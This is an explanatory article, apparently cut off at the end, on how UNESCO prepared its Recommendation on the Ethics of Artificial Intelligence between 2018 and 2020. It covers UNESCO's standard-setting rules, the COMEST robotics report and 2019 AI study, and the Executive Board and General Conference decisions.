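# How UNESCO came to convene its expert group on the ethics of artificial intelligence, 2018–2020

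## How UNESCO sets international standards, and its work on technology ethics before 2018

In March 2020 Audrey Azoulay, the Director-General of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO), appointed 24 experts to write the first draft of an international recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). UNESCO had spent two years preparing for the appointment of this Ad Hoc Expert Group (AHEG), under a procedure that dates from the early 1950s and has also produced recommendations on museums and on the status of artists. After the group wrote its draft, governments negotiated over the text, and UNESCO's Member States adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021.

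### Who decides what

The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) provides for a General Conference, an Executive Board and a Secretariat. Every Member State sits in the General Conference, which meets in ordinary session every two years. Each has one vote, and most decisions require a simple majority of those present and voting. The Conference sets UNESCO's policy, and only it can adopt a recommendation or a convention.

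Between sessions the work passes to the Executive Board, made up of 58 states that the Conference elects for terms of about four years. The Board prepares the Conference's agenda, examines the draft programme and budget, and oversees how the Secretariat carries out the programme. It meets at least four times every two years. Each seat belongs to a state, but the Constitution asks the state's government to try to send a representative with competence in one of UNESCO's fields.

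The Secretariat consists of the Director-General and the staff. The Board nominates the Director-General, and the Conference appoints them for a four-year term, renewable once. The Director-General takes part in the meetings of both bodies without a vote, makes proposals to them and directs the staff who prepare their documents. No one in the Secretariat may take instructions from a government. The Director-General can therefore do much to start a standard and shape its early drafts, but cannot adopt it.

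### Conventions, recommendations and declarations

UNESCO calls any text that sets international norms a "standard-setting instrument". The strongest kind is the convention, a treaty that binds the states that ratify or otherwise formally accept it. The Conference needs a two-thirds majority to adopt one.

The General Conference needs only a simple majority to adopt a recommendation. Article 1(b) of the Rules of Procedure on recommendations and conventions, in UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996), defines a recommendation as a text in which the Conference "formulates principles and norms for the international regulation of any particular question". The Conference then invites Member States to take "whatever legislative or other steps may be required" to apply those norms on their own territory, in keeping with their constitutional practice. *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation*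 (2020), the working document UNESCO gave the AHEG, repeats this definition word for word and explains that states do not ratify recommendations. UNESCO intends a recommendation to influence national laws and practices, and invites states to report on what they have done, generally every four years.

Member States don't have to follow the content of a recommendation, but the Constitution gives them two procedural duties that are stronger than "invites" suggests. Each must submit the text to its competent national authorities within a year of the session that adopted it, and each must report to UNESCO on the action it has taken. The four-year reporting cycle is a practice and does not appear in the 1996 Rules. Under the Rules, a first report is due two months before the next ordinary session of the Conference, which may request further reports.

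It is doubtful how much this reporting achieves. *Evaluation of UNESCO's Periodic Reporting on the Culture Sector's Conventions and Recommendations* (Sediakina-Rivière and Saunders, 2024), a study from UNESCO's own evaluation office, drew on survey answers from 110 countries. On average, 56 people in a country contributed to its reporting. Yet too few states responded to show reliable regional or global patterns. The states described their own performance, often without sources, and the many yes-or-no questions yielded little detail. Reporting rates had, however, risen for nearly all the instruments since the previous round. The evaluation covers culture and postdates the events of 2018–2020, but it examines the same reporting duty that applies to every UNESCO recommendation. Those who preferred a recommendation on AI because states would have to report on it were therefore relying on a fairly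 weak mechanism.

A declaration states general principles and has no comparable reporting procedure. It also falls outside the Rules on recommendations and conventions, and a 1978 resolution allowed the General Conference to set a separate timetable for each declaration. The best-known example in the ethics of science is UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights*. The Conference decided at one session that its bioethics instrument should be a declaration, and adopted the text at the next, in 2005.

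Although a declaration is a weaker form than a recommendation, UNESCO (2017) still called the bioethics declaration a critical reference point for global action twelve years after its adoption. This assessment came from an in-house evaluation of UNESCO's ethics programme, though an external consultant conducted it. At the time, UNESCO was preparing two further texts on the ethics of science, a declaration on climate change and a revision of its 1974 recommendation on scientific researchers. It therefore had recent precedents for both declarations and recommendations when AI came up.

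### From a proposal to an adopted text

Making a recommendation takes at least two sessions of the General Conference. At the first, the Conference decides whether it wants one. It cannot vote on the text until the next ordinary session, normally two years later.

A proposal reaches the first of these sessions only if a preliminary study of the technical and legal aspects of the problem has been written and the Executive Board has examined the proposal at least ninety days before the session opens. The Rules do not specify who writes the study. The 1978 resolution added that a proposal to begin such a study should itself come before the Conference as a draft resolution. The Board may attach comments and may ask the Secretariat or outside experts for a more thorough study. At least seventy days before the session, the Director-General sends all Member States the preliminary study and the Board's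 observations and decisions.

The Conference then considers, under Article 6, whether states should regulate the matter internationally and, if so, how far and whether by convention or recommendation. Each decision needs only a simple majority. The Conference may also postpone the decision to a later session and ask the Director-General to report on whether regulation is desirable and by what method.

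If the answer is yes, a fixed calendar runs backwards from the opening of the session that will vote on the text.

| Latest date before the session opens | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 months | The Director-General's preliminary report reaches Member States, with or without a first draft |
| 10 months | Member States' comments reach the Director-General |
| 7 months | The Director-General sends Member States a final report with one or more draft texts |
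| 4 months | A special committee of experts appointed by Member States convenes, if the Conference has decided to have one |
| 70 days | The special committee sends Member States the draft it has approved |

Consultation takes up fourteen of the twenty-four months between sessions of the Conference, which leaves about ten to prepare the preliminary report that states comment on. The Conference decided in November 2019 to have a recommendation on AI ethics ready for its November 2021 session, so the preliminary report had to reach governments by September 2020.

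The Rules do not provide for a body like the AHEG. After a positive decision, the Conference instructs the Director-General to prepare the preliminary report, but the Rules do not specify how to prepare it or who should help. The only experts they mention at the drafting stage are the technical and legal specialists on the special committee, which is optional and whose specialists are appointed by governments. A drafting group of independent people chosen by the Director-General is compatible with the procedure but not part of it, and its draft has no formal standing until the Director-General sends it out.

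At the second session the Conference debates the text, may amend it, and adopts it by simple majority. If a convention wins a simple majority but not the two thirds it needs, the Conference may turn it into a recommendation. The Conference can also suspend most of the Rules by a two-thirds vote in special circumstances, but never the provisions on majorities.

### Mandates for the information society and the internet

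UNESCO later argued that AI ethics was within its remit, relying partly on the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held in two rounds, in 2003 and 2005. According to UNESCO, the summit asked it to lead and facilitate international work on the "ethical dimension of the information society", and the UN General Assembly confirmed the request in 2015.

This gave UNESCO a real, though somewhat stretched, claim to work on AI ethics. The governments at the summit were thinking about the spread of computers and networks, well before machine learning products were common. The mandate covers AI only if AI is treated as part of the information society, which is a reasonable reading. Other agencies also had claims to the subject. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for information and communication technologies, began a yearly AI for Good summit in 2017, and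 the ethical development of AI was a prominent subject at the first one.

The other precedent was a framework for the internet called "Internet Universality", which UNESCO's Member States endorsed in 2015. Its four principles, abbreviated as R.O.A.M., are that the internet should respect human rights (R), be open (O), be accessible to all (A), and develop with the participation of many kinds of stakeholder (M), including governments, companies, civil society and technical experts. UNESCO later turned the principles into indicators for measuring conditions in each country, and in 2019 it published a study that applied the principles to AI. The principles gave UNESCO a vocabulary that its members had already accepted. But they were meant for a network, and they offer little direct guidance on machines that make decisions, such as who is responsible for a bad decision. UNESCO's advisers on the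 ethics of technology had taken up that problem by 2017.

### COMEST

Those advisers form the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, or COMEST after its French name. UNESCO decided to create it in 1997, and the Executive Board adopted its statutes on 7 May 1998, so sources differ on its founding year. It held its first ordinary session in Oslo in 1999.

Under UNESCO's *Statutes of the COMEST* (1998), the commission advises UNESCO on its programme in the ethics of science and technology. It is also a forum for ideas, watches for early signs of risk, advises decision-makers, and encourages discussion between scientists, decision-makers and the public. It has 18 members from fields such as science, engineering, law and philosophy. They serve four-year terms in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments. Member States may attend the meetings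 as observers.

COMEST is more independent of governments than of UNESCO's leadership. The Director-General appoints its members after consulting national commissions and academies of science, draws up its agenda after consulting COMEST's president, convenes its sessions, and provides its secretariat. COMEST can recommend whatever it chooses, but the Director-General passes its advice to the Executive Board and the General Conference.

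In one of its early assignments, COMEST worked with the International Council for Science to study whether scientists should have a code of conduct. It decided that UNESCO would develop the ethical framework and each discipline would write its own code. Sydnes, a former president of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, writes in *Ethical Advice across Scientific and Geographic Borders* that a group in the union had a draft code ready by 2008. The union's leadership did not want a traditional code, so the group rewrote it, but attempts to win formal approval for the final version failed. The group published it as a journal article in 2011. COMEST meanwhile moved on to the precautionary principle, the teaching of ethics, nanotechnology, water and energy.

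UNESCO's August 2017 evaluation found COMEST relevant and its reports valuable, but it also found that the advisory bodies had no broad way of consulting people in the Member States. It recorded strong support for integrating COMEST more closely with UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, perhaps through a merger. The programme's managers agreed with the spirit of the evaluation but said they lacked the money and staff to carry out all its proposals. The criticism has some bearing on AI, because COMEST's eighteen eminent members can produce a good analysis, but without wider consultation it is hard to present their conclusions as the considered view of the world's countries.

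### The robotics report of 2017

A month later COMEST adopted a report on the ethics of robots. According to British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*, the idea came from the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, an organization of scientists concerned with weapons and war. The president of Pugwash is automatically a member of COMEST, and the physicist John Finney stood in for the president from 2012 to 2017. Finney's (2019) account of the report's conclusions is well informed but partisan, because it is part of an argument against autonomous weapons.

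According to Finney, COMEST distinguished between deterministic and cognitive robots. A deterministic robot follows a program and behaves predictably. Responsibility for its actions is clear, and ordinary law can largely deal with it. A cognitive robot learns from experience, from human teachers and potentially on its own. It can reach decisions that no programmer could have predicted, so people can estimate its behaviour only statistically. Finney writes that in surroundings unlike those where it learned, its behaviour is essentially random and could be catastrophic. It is therefore hard to say who is responsible for what a cognitive robot does.

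This argument is right that systems that learn from examples tend to be least reliable where conditions differ from their training, though "random" overstates it. Its conclusion about responsibility is weaker. Unpredictability makes it difficult to find someone at fault, but the law can hold someone liable without fault. Many legal systems make an animal's owner pay for harm the owner could not have foreseen, and a legislature could treat the operator of a learning machine the same way.

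COMEST held that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians or keep force in proportion to the threat, as the law of war requires, and that no one can legitimately give a machine the authority to kill. Technical progress could weaken the first objection but would not affect the second, which is moral. COMEST recommended that humans keep control over weapons and the use of force, and British Pugwash lists a complete ban on developing and using autonomous weapons among its recommendations.

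COMEST proposed a framework of values for robots in general, linked by human responsibility. Finney lists dignity, privacy, the avoidance of harm, justice and the interdependence of humans, animals and the environment among these values, and responsibility includes liability, transparency and accountability. Genethique's *UNESCO's ethics commission publishes a report on robotics* (2017) reported that the framework could apply at every level, from codes of behaviour for engineers to national laws and international conventions. COMEST had thus begun to think about international rules for machines that learn before UNESCO had any plan for an instrument on AI. But its subject was still robots, and much of the AI that people were already using, such as in search engines and news feeds, was not part of a robot.

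## The COMEST study of February 2019

In August 2018 Azoulay, the Director-General, asked COMEST to look beyond robots and write a preliminary study of the ethics of AI as a whole. UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo relativo a la ética* (2019), prepared for the General Conference with the COMEST study attached, attributes the request to her. UNESCO's later report to governments, reprinted in *UNESCO AI Ethics Report* (2020), gives the month but not who made the request.

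The study's stated purpose was to inform UNESCO's own thinking. Azoulay could consult her own advisory commission without a vote of Member States, and she did so eight months before the Executive Board examined the case for an instrument. Some governments had already shown interest; in June 2018 the delegations of Brazil and Turkey organized a seminar on AI at UNESCO in Paris.

COMEST set up an "extended working group" that included three experts from outside the commission. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a COMEST member and philosopher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, helped coordinate it. Within weeks of the request, he moderated a public round table on AI in Paris with specialists in law, medicine, philosophy and other fields, according to *UNESCO holds roundtable on ethics of AI* (2018), a notice from the China Association for Science and Technology.

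The small group completed its study on 26 February 2019, six months after the request. The study built on the robotics report and on COMEST's work on the "internet of things", meaning everyday objects that exchange data over networks. COMEST called the study an exploration and warned that it did not necessarily represent the views of Member States, but UNESCO later described it as the "technical basis" for the General Conference's discussion.

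### AI as a "cognitive technology"

COMEST called AI a "cognitive technology" because AI machines can learn and do mental tasks that only people used to do. It concluded that a technology that changes thinking falls by its nature within UNESCO's remit, because UNESCO's core fields of education, science, culture and communication all depend on how people think and learn.

Verbeek made the same point on a panel in Geneva in April 2019. According to the live captions of WSIS Forum's *The Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he called AI "a technology of the mind" and compared it to writing, which changed how memory works, and to the printing press, without which there would have been no scientific revolution.

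This is a good argument for UNESCO to have a say on AI, but a weaker one for UNESCO to write general rules. COMEST itself listed transport, finance and the armed forces among the fields using AI, and UNESCO has little authority over any of them.

COMEST found no agreed definition of AI. It traced the term to a 1955 research proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues, who conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. COMEST divided the field into "theoretical" AI, which uses AI concepts to answer questions about humans and other living things, and "pragmatic" AI, which engineers machines to do work that would otherwise need human intelligence.

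COMEST contrasted "weak AI", which only imitates human intelligence and can do a limited number of narrowly defined tasks, with "strong AI", a genuine intelligence as general as a human being's. It treated strong AI as a theoretical question. It held that pragmatic AI raised direct ethical concerns, such as the loss of traditional jobs, and that the theoretical questions, which touched on free will and human uniqueness, had serious but indirect ethical implications.

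That was a reasonable account in 2019, when a typical system did one job, but it is now badly out of date. Companies have since built general-purpose models that write, program, translate and solve unfamiliar problems, so generality has become a matter of engineering. COMEST's remark that AI could exceed human abilities in reasoning, language and even creativity has held up much better.

### Findings in UNESCO's fields

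Most of the study applies this account to UNESCO's areas of work. In education, COMEST thought that "lifelong learning" might have to become continuous education, with new kinds of courses and diplomas, as machines changed the labour market. It wanted people to learn the basics of AI and think critically about the output of algorithms. It also wanted engineers to study ethics.

Other speakers on the Geneva panel gave reasons to doubt how much that last proposal would achieve. Salma Abbasi, who headed the e-Worldwide Group, thought that ethics teaching comes too late if it starts with graduates who already face commercial pressure. Mei Lin Fung, a co-founder of the People-Centered Internet, said that engineers who see a problem often have nowhere to take it, because their employers need to ship the product. An ethics course may help engineers recognize a danger, but it doesn't give them the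 power to stop a release.

COMEST's concern about AI in science was that a machine-learning system may predict a result accurately without anyone being able to explain why the prediction works. COMEST thought this challenged the usual ideas of scientific understanding. It asked scientists to introduce AI responsibly, and wanted people to evaluate and control decisions based on an AI system's output.

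COMEST saw AI as a powerful tool for artists but thought it also put their rights and pay in doubt. It asked for a multilingual approach, and Verbeek brought up how machine translation might affect the future of small languages. In communication, COMEST wanted AI to strengthen freedom of expression and good journalism without spreading disinformation. It did not think regulation alone could solve many of these problems, and repeated UNESCO's preference for involving companies, civil society and other groups in making the rules.

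On gender, COMEST gave the example of an Amazon recruitment tool that learned to favour men because the company had trained it on past applications, most of them from men. In the captions from Geneva, Verbeek describes a company that hired only white middle-aged men, which overstates the case. Reuters, which broke the story in October 2018, reported a bias against women, and Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

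The real case still supports COMEST's point. Amazon's data may have been an accurate record of its past hiring decisions. The mistake was to treat those past decisions as the standard for a good applicant, and correcting errors in the data would not have fixed that. COMEST was therefore right to ask for checks on the algorithm, the training data and how people use the output.

For Africa, COMEST recommended that governments build AI into national development policy and draw on African cultures, values and knowledge. In December 2018, participants at a UNESCO forum in Benguerir, Morocco, had called for an AI strategy for the continent. Development can conflict with other aims in the study, such as privacy, and a government that cannot achieve both at once needs to know which should take priority. In Geneva, Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the think tank The Future Society, gave the example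 of a poor farmer who might get cheaper credit by giving up privacy. Miailhe thought that policymakers should reject this trade-off and start from the needs of the most vulnerable.

### Human control and existential risk

COMEST mentioned existential risk in one sentence of its introduction, which reported that public thinkers such as the physicist Stephen Hawking feared AI might threaten humanity's existence because it could take control of many aspects of daily life and of how society is organized. COMEST described strong AI as theoretical, which helps explain why no section of the study is devoted to this fear.

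The study covers loss of control in a more limited way. In its discussion of peace, COMEST suggested using AI to learn what drives conflicts, but insisted that AI should never operate outside human control. This continues the position on weapons in the robotics report. The discussion does not include a method for keeping AI under human control.

In Geneva, Verbeek said that AI "is not going to take over the world" and that people who frame the discussion that way fail to ask how to deal with AI well. Speculation can crowd out attention to present harms, but people can study both those harms and possible future risks. The limits of the systems of 2019 were poor evidence about what later ones would do.

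On the same panel, Konstantinos Karachalios, the managing director of the standards body of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), gave an example of a risk that doesn't require machines to take over. If a government links an AI system to its response to nuclear attack, an error could be catastrophic. He said that people had avoided this in the past by distrusting their computers, and he worried about what would happen if they stopped. Developers have since given AI systems much more freedom to act on their own, which makes the gap in COMEST's study look larger now.

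### The rival texts

COMEST was one of many bodies working on the ethics of AI. The European University Association's notice *Artificial intelligence* records that the European Commission had appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. The group presented its draft guidelines on 18 December and received more than 500 comments by 1 February 2019, according to the Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). It was still revising the guidelines when COMEST finished its study.

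The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, had formed its own expert group in May 2018. Karine Perset of the OECD said in Geneva that the group included governments from outside the organization, and UNESCO was also a member. The OECD expected to adopt its principles in May 2019 and expected them to be the first agreement between governments on AI.

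COMEST's survey of the field also covered a Council of Europe committee on human rights and automated data processing, an IEEE initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, and a joint group of the International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization on AI in health. France, Britain and the United States had each produced national reports.

The first systematic count appeared a few months after the study. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected the principles and guidelines that companies, research institutions and public bodies had issued. According to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), they found 84 documents, 88% of them published after 2016. Private companies had written 22.6% and government agencies 21.4%. The United States and Britain together accounted for about 40%.

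No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five were common: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed substantially over what these principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to, and how to put them into practice.

These findings help UNESCO's case, because a field so dominated by two countries had room for a text that almost every state had negotiated, and principles that everyone interprets differently need someone to define them. But they give little support for another list of principles. Amandeep Singh Gill, who ran the secretariat of the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation, told the Geneva audience that more than 100 initiatives already existed and that people seemed to be discovering principles as if for the first time. Gill thought it was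 more important to put them into practice.

### Why COMEST wanted a recommendation

COMEST's argument about what form an instrument should take starts from the growing number of declarations on AI in 2017 and 2018. COMEST cited the Asilomar principles, which came out of a conference of AI researchers and others in California; the Montreal Declaration, which began at the Université de Montréal; and the Toronto Declaration, in which human rights groups applied existing rights to machine learning.

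A declaration from UNESCO would add to the existing statements on AI ethics. COMEST feared that it would contain only abstract principles and might never become a reference for others, and noted that it would not bind states. A recommendation would take longer to prepare, but it could include specific proposals, and Member States would have to report on what they had done to carry it out. COMEST added that a recommendation would complement the work of the OECD, which it saw as mainly economic.

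The point about binding force fails, because a recommendation does not bind states either. If legal force were what mattered, COMEST should have argued for a convention, but it presented the choice as between a declaration and a recommendation. Soon afterwards, the Director-General's study treated the recommendation's non-binding character as an advantage.

COMEST may also have overestimated the difference in time between adopting a declaration and a recommendation. The bioethics declaration took two sessions of the General Conference, as a recommendation normally does. The worry that a declaration would be overlooked was reasonable because AI was a crowded field, but a recommendation could be overlooked as well, and by UNESCO's account the bioethics declaration became a reference.

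According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), several countries have adopted the principles of UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation, and states in Latin America and the Caribbean expressly aligned themselves with it in their Santiago Declaration. Nobody can know whether a UNESCO declaration would have been taken up as widely, though UNESCO's universal membership would have backed either form.

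COMEST's description of the OECD was only partly right. Perset said that the OECD gave as much attention to economic growth and well-being as to the risks of AI, but the OECD's five principles also covered human rights, fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. UNESCO could add a much wider membership and its own fields of work. It also added a focus on gender. *The Gender Code* (2025) finds that UNESCO's Recommendation puts gender at the forefront of AI policy, unlike the texts of the OECD and the G20 group of large economies.

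That leaves specificity and reporting. A declaration can be specific too, but a recommendation asks states to take legislative or other steps, which gives its drafters a reason to spell those steps out. Negotiation works against specificity. Perset said the OECD's text had to be as short as possible for governments to agree on it, and UNESCO has many more governments to satisfy. The finished Recommendation nevertheless supports COMEST's view on specificity. Its provisions on gender, for instance, ask states to encourage women's entrepreneurship and to involve women at every stage of an AI system's life.

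Reporting by states is the only advantage inherent in a recommendation, but their reports tend to be too thin for this to matter much. COMEST had a moderately good case for a recommendation, based mostly on the chance to be specific.

### The twelve principles

The COMEST study ended with twelve principles that a recommendation might contain. UNESCO later explained that COMEST had distilled them from existing conventions and literature. In only two of them, responsibility and good governance, did COMEST say who must act. For the other ten, the table lists those best placed to comply.

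| Who would have to act | Principle | What COMEST asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who develops or uses AI | Human rights | AI that meets international human rights standards |
| | Flourishing | AI that improves the quality of life |
| | Democracy | Development and use in line with democratic principles |
| | Sustainability | Weighing benefits against the environmental impact of the whole production cycle |
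| Designers of AI systems | Inclusiveness | Avoiding bias and a new digital divide, and allowing for diversity |
| | Autonomy | Human control at all times |
| | Explainability | Systems that can give insight into how they work |
| | Transparency | Openness about the data used in training |
| Developers and companies | Responsibility | Taking ethics into consideration when developing autonomous systems |
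| Governments and public institutions | Awareness and literacy | Citizens with a basic understanding of AI |
| | Accountability | Arrangements for deciding who answers for the decisions of AI systems |
| | Good governance | Regular government reports on the use of AI in policing, intelligence and security |

Verbeek told the Geneva audience that many organizations were drawing up such principles and "they all look the same". He said COMEST had tried to add attention to communities as well as individuals, through values such as cultural diversity, inclusiveness and a fuller idea of democracy. COMEST's list also included human rights and sustainability. Ienca and Vayena, in a report for the Council of Europe (2020), found that nearly half of the non-binding AI texts they reviewed did not explicitly recommend promoting human rights or warn against violating them, and that sustainability received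 too little attention.

The wording is often loose. Taken literally, "human control at all times" would rule out a spam filter that deletes messages while its owner sleeps. COMEST might have meant that a person must approve each decision, or that someone must be able to switch the system off, which is a very different requirement. In Verbeek's own explanation of autonomy, people should be able to recognize how AI affects their choices and develop a critical relation to it, which they could do without controlling the system.

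COMEST's one-line principle of transparency has a similar problem. A hospital that published the data behind a diagnostic system could expose its patients, and the principle leaves unclear whether describing the data would be enough. A company could satisfy the principle of responsibility by thinking about ethics without changing anything it does.

Good governance is more specific than most of the other eleven principles. It asks governments to publish reports on police use of AI, and outsiders can check whether they do. Governments had more reason to resist it than any other principle, because it also covers their intelligence services. Most of the others are close to the abstract principles that COMEST had warned a declaration would produce, so a recommendation would have to supply the detail. The AHEG, which revised the list in 2020, found it easier to identify principles than to clarify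 what they meant.

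## From the study to the General Conference's decision, March to November 2019

COMEST's study gave Azoulay written support for an idea that UNESCO had been promoting since mid-2018. In the July–September 2018 issue of *The UNESCO Courier*, she said that no international ethical framework covered all uses of AI. She wanted UNESCO to lead a worldwide debate that could establish common ethical principles "if Member States so wish". The issue's editorial went further, calling an international regulatory instrument essential and describing UNESCO as already at work on one, although the Executive Board would not examine a proposal until April 2019.

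On a visit to Beijing, Azoulay again called for a global debate, according to Business Standard's *Unesco Director General seeks global debate on AI*. She made a fuller case that December in the United Nations' magazine, the *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2018). She wrote that companies, governments and research centres were all asking for ethical rules, but nobody was coordinating them well enough. She thought the discussion had to be global to avoid a "pick-and-choose" approach to ethics.

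This is a sensible worry, because a company facing dozens of ethical codes can sign the least demanding one. But a UNESCO text would be one more code to choose from unless governments turned it into law, so the argument depends on what Member States do after adopting it. Azoulay again said that any principles would need their agreement.

### The Paris conference of March 2019

On 4 March 2019, six days after COMEST finished its study, UNESCO and the Japanese government held a conference in Paris on principles for AI. Azoulay told the conference that the time was "more than ripe" to define ethical principles, according to IT Edge News' *UNESCO Conference on Artificial Intelligence urges human-centred governance of AI*. She presented the COMEST study as scientific support for Member States' own thinking.

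A few speakers were wary of general principles. Digital Watch's *Principles for AI* (2019) reports that Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, thought people needed to understand AI's uses better before they could discuss its ethics. Nicolas Economou, chief executive of the legal technology company H5, found it extremely hard to discuss AI governance in the abstract. He said the law already had agreed principles, and the task was to apply them to AI. Courts know a good deal about discrimination and negligence, but many countries' laws barely cover who must explain an automated decision, and a new text could help there.

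Fabrizio Hochschild, an Assistant Secretary-General in the office of the UN Secretary-General, questioned the kind of instrument UNESCO was about to propose. He agreed that the world needed principles for AI, but linked the popularity of non-binding agreements to a shift from cooperation to competition, and warned that "we cannot rely on everyone to be good". He said that if governments left AI to the market, people would get useful applications but lose privacy, and inequality would grow.

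Hochschild was right that a non-binding text cannot stop a government or company determined to ignore it. A treaty might not stop them either, since it binds only the states that join. It would also take longer, and other speakers complained that international rules already lagged behind technology. In November 2019 the General Conference adopted a convention on recognizing higher education qualifications, which needed twenty ratifications to take effect, according to UNESCO Uganda's *Outcomes of the 40th General Conference 12-27 November 2019*. It did not enter into force until March 2023. Hochschild's warning is a better argument for adopting a recommendation and then binding law than for waiting for a treaty.

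In its press release on the conference, reproduced in UP' Magazine's *Participants at UNESCO World Conference on Artificial Intelligence call for rights-based governance*, UNESCO announced that the COMEST study would go to the Executive Board in April. It said the coming dialogue with Member States was intended to move towards a new standard-setting instrument.

### The Executive Board and item 42

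UNESCO's *Provisional Agenda and Timetable of Work* (2019), dated 8 March, lists a possible instrument on the ethics of AI as item 42, with the note "Item proposed by the Director-General". It was one of nine "additional items" at the end of the agenda. Member States had proposed the other eight, including an International Day of the Olive Tree (Lebanon and Tunisia) and an International Day of Education (35 sponsors).

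Azoulay formally initiated the AI item and no state sponsored it, though some were clearly interested. She wrote that Member States had repeatedly expressed support for UNESCO's plans on AI, and the Board's agenda also included a proposal for an international AI research centre in Slovenia.

The Board's decision, 206 EX/Decision 42, appears in UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo* (2019), the Spanish version of document 40 C/67. The Board put the question on the agenda of the General Conference's November session and recommended that the Conference invite Azoulay to submit a draft recommendation to the next session, in 2021. If the Conference agreed, the Board wanted it to ask for enough face-to-face consultations between governments on the text. The Board also asked Azoulay to report in the autumn on what other international organizations were doing about AI.

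The preamble to the decision deals mainly with inequality between countries. The Board feared that AI would widen the technological gap, and it called for attention to developing countries' needs through the transfer of AI technology, training, and access to data. These are demands on richer states and their companies, and the ethics of AI design would not by itself address them.

In one clause the Board referred to a standard-setting instrument "or" a standard-setting document, perhaps as a compromise with members who were not ready to commit to an instrument. If so, those members gained little, because the last clause specifies a recommendation.

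UNESCO summarized the Board's discussion for the General Conference. Many members thought that a recommendation would help states to act in fields such as education and culture, and that the reports on it would spread good practice. The reservations in the summary concern how UNESCO would do the work:

- Members wanted UNESCO to define the scope of its work and avoid duplicating what others were doing, especially other UN bodies.
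- They asked for a process that was open to companies and civil society but also "clearly intergovernmental", with experts from governments meeting in person in Paris.
- They wanted African countries and experts from developing countries to take part, and wanted the text to allow for differences in national law and capacity.
- Many wanted UNESCO's regular budget to pay for the work.

The summary does not attribute these points to named states, so readers cannot tell whether the emphasis on governments came from a few members or most of them. The Secretariat wrote the summary for a proposal by its own head and may have softened some objections. The Board recommended the instrument despite the objections.

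### The Director-General's study

The Board had two studies with nearly the same title before it. Azoulay submitted the Director-General's study, whose seventeen paragraphs deal mainly with whether UNESCO should prepare an instrument and in what form. Its annex was the much longer COMEST study, which covers the ethics of AI itself. Independent experts wrote most of the COMEST study, although a UNESCO staff member also belonged to the fifteen-person working group. On 30 July 2019 UNESCO reissued both studies as document 40 C/67, with the Board's comments and a draft resolution for the General Conference.

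Azoulay's main argument for an instrument was that AI crosses borders, so lasting solutions can be found only at the global level. That claim is too strong, because a national regulator can order a hospital to stop using a faulty diagnostic system, whoever built it. But developers sell the same system in many countries, and a small country acting alone has little influence over them. Common standards would help such a country, provided that larger countries applied them too.

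She also hoped that an instrument would document the social changes AI brings about and help build universal values into AI systems. States' reports could help document those changes. Building in values depends on the companies and researchers who design the systems, and a recommendation influences them mainly through what governments require.

Azoulay wrote that the reports mentioned in the COMEST study agreed on the urgent need for a global, non-binding instrument in the form of a recommendation. It is hard to believe that all of them did, since they include French, British and American reports written to advise their own countries. COMEST itself had made the case for a recommendation over a declaration. Azoulay also argued, more convincingly, that a non-binding text would be more flexible and suit the complexity of the subject. Flexibility matters for a technology that changes quickly,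 though Hochschild had criticized this same feature in March.

The study contains no cost figure. Azoulay wrote that the Secretariat had carefully assessed the cost, and that voluntary contributions could cover part of it because UNESCO was short of money. Many Board members welcomed such contributions but thought that UNESCO should pay for standard-setting from its regular budget, since it is one of the organization's statutory duties. Their concern was reasonable, because a process that depends on donors may stall when none come forward, and donors may gain influence over UNESCO's priorities. The General Conference then raised the budget by 3%, to $534.6 million, which Azoulay called the first increase in 20 years. The Netherlands, Kuwait and Japan nevertheless helped to pay for the negotiations in 2021.

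### The parallel case of open science

Azoulay proposed a second recommendation at the same Board session, on open science, which means making research and its results freely available. The Board treated it more cautiously than AI. It advised the Conference to order a draft of the AI recommendation. For open science, the Board's programme commission proposed only to put the subject on the Conference's agenda and continue consultations towards a "possible" recommendation, according to UNESCO's *Draft Decisions Recommended by the Programme and External Relations Commission (PX)* (2019).

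However, the commission also wanted governments to meet in person to discuss open science, and wanted UNESCO to address the technological divide between rich and poor countries in that case too. Members therefore seem to have wanted these things for new UNESCO standards in general, not only for AI.

In November the General Conference approved work on two recommendations, one on AI ethics and one on open science, both due in 2021. The approval of both makes it less likely that the urgency of AI alone explains the decision. Azoulay was trying to make UNESCO relevant to current problems after years of budget cuts, and she had more than one new standard in mind. At the end of the session she cited AI ethics, open science and the education of refugees as evidence that UNESCO's mandate was important.

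### What the General Conference decided

The General Conference met in Paris from 12 to 27 November 2019. Its commission on the social and human sciences sat on 20 and 21 November, according to *第40回ユネスコ総会の結果について（報告）* (2020), a report by Japan's education ministry (MEXT). The plenary adopted the resolution on AI, 40 C/Resolution 37, probably on 26 or 27 November.

It is also uncertain whether the Conference voted on the resolution. UNESCO's summary of the session, published by UNESCO Uganda, describes a "spirit of consensus" and says UNESCO prefers to decide everything by consensus. It mentions no vote on AI, so the Conference probably adopted the resolution without one. But the remark about consensus is general, and the summary does not give any state's position on the AI proposal.

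The draft resolution in 40 C/67 has three operative clauses, all of which reappear in UNESCO's later accounts of the adopted text.

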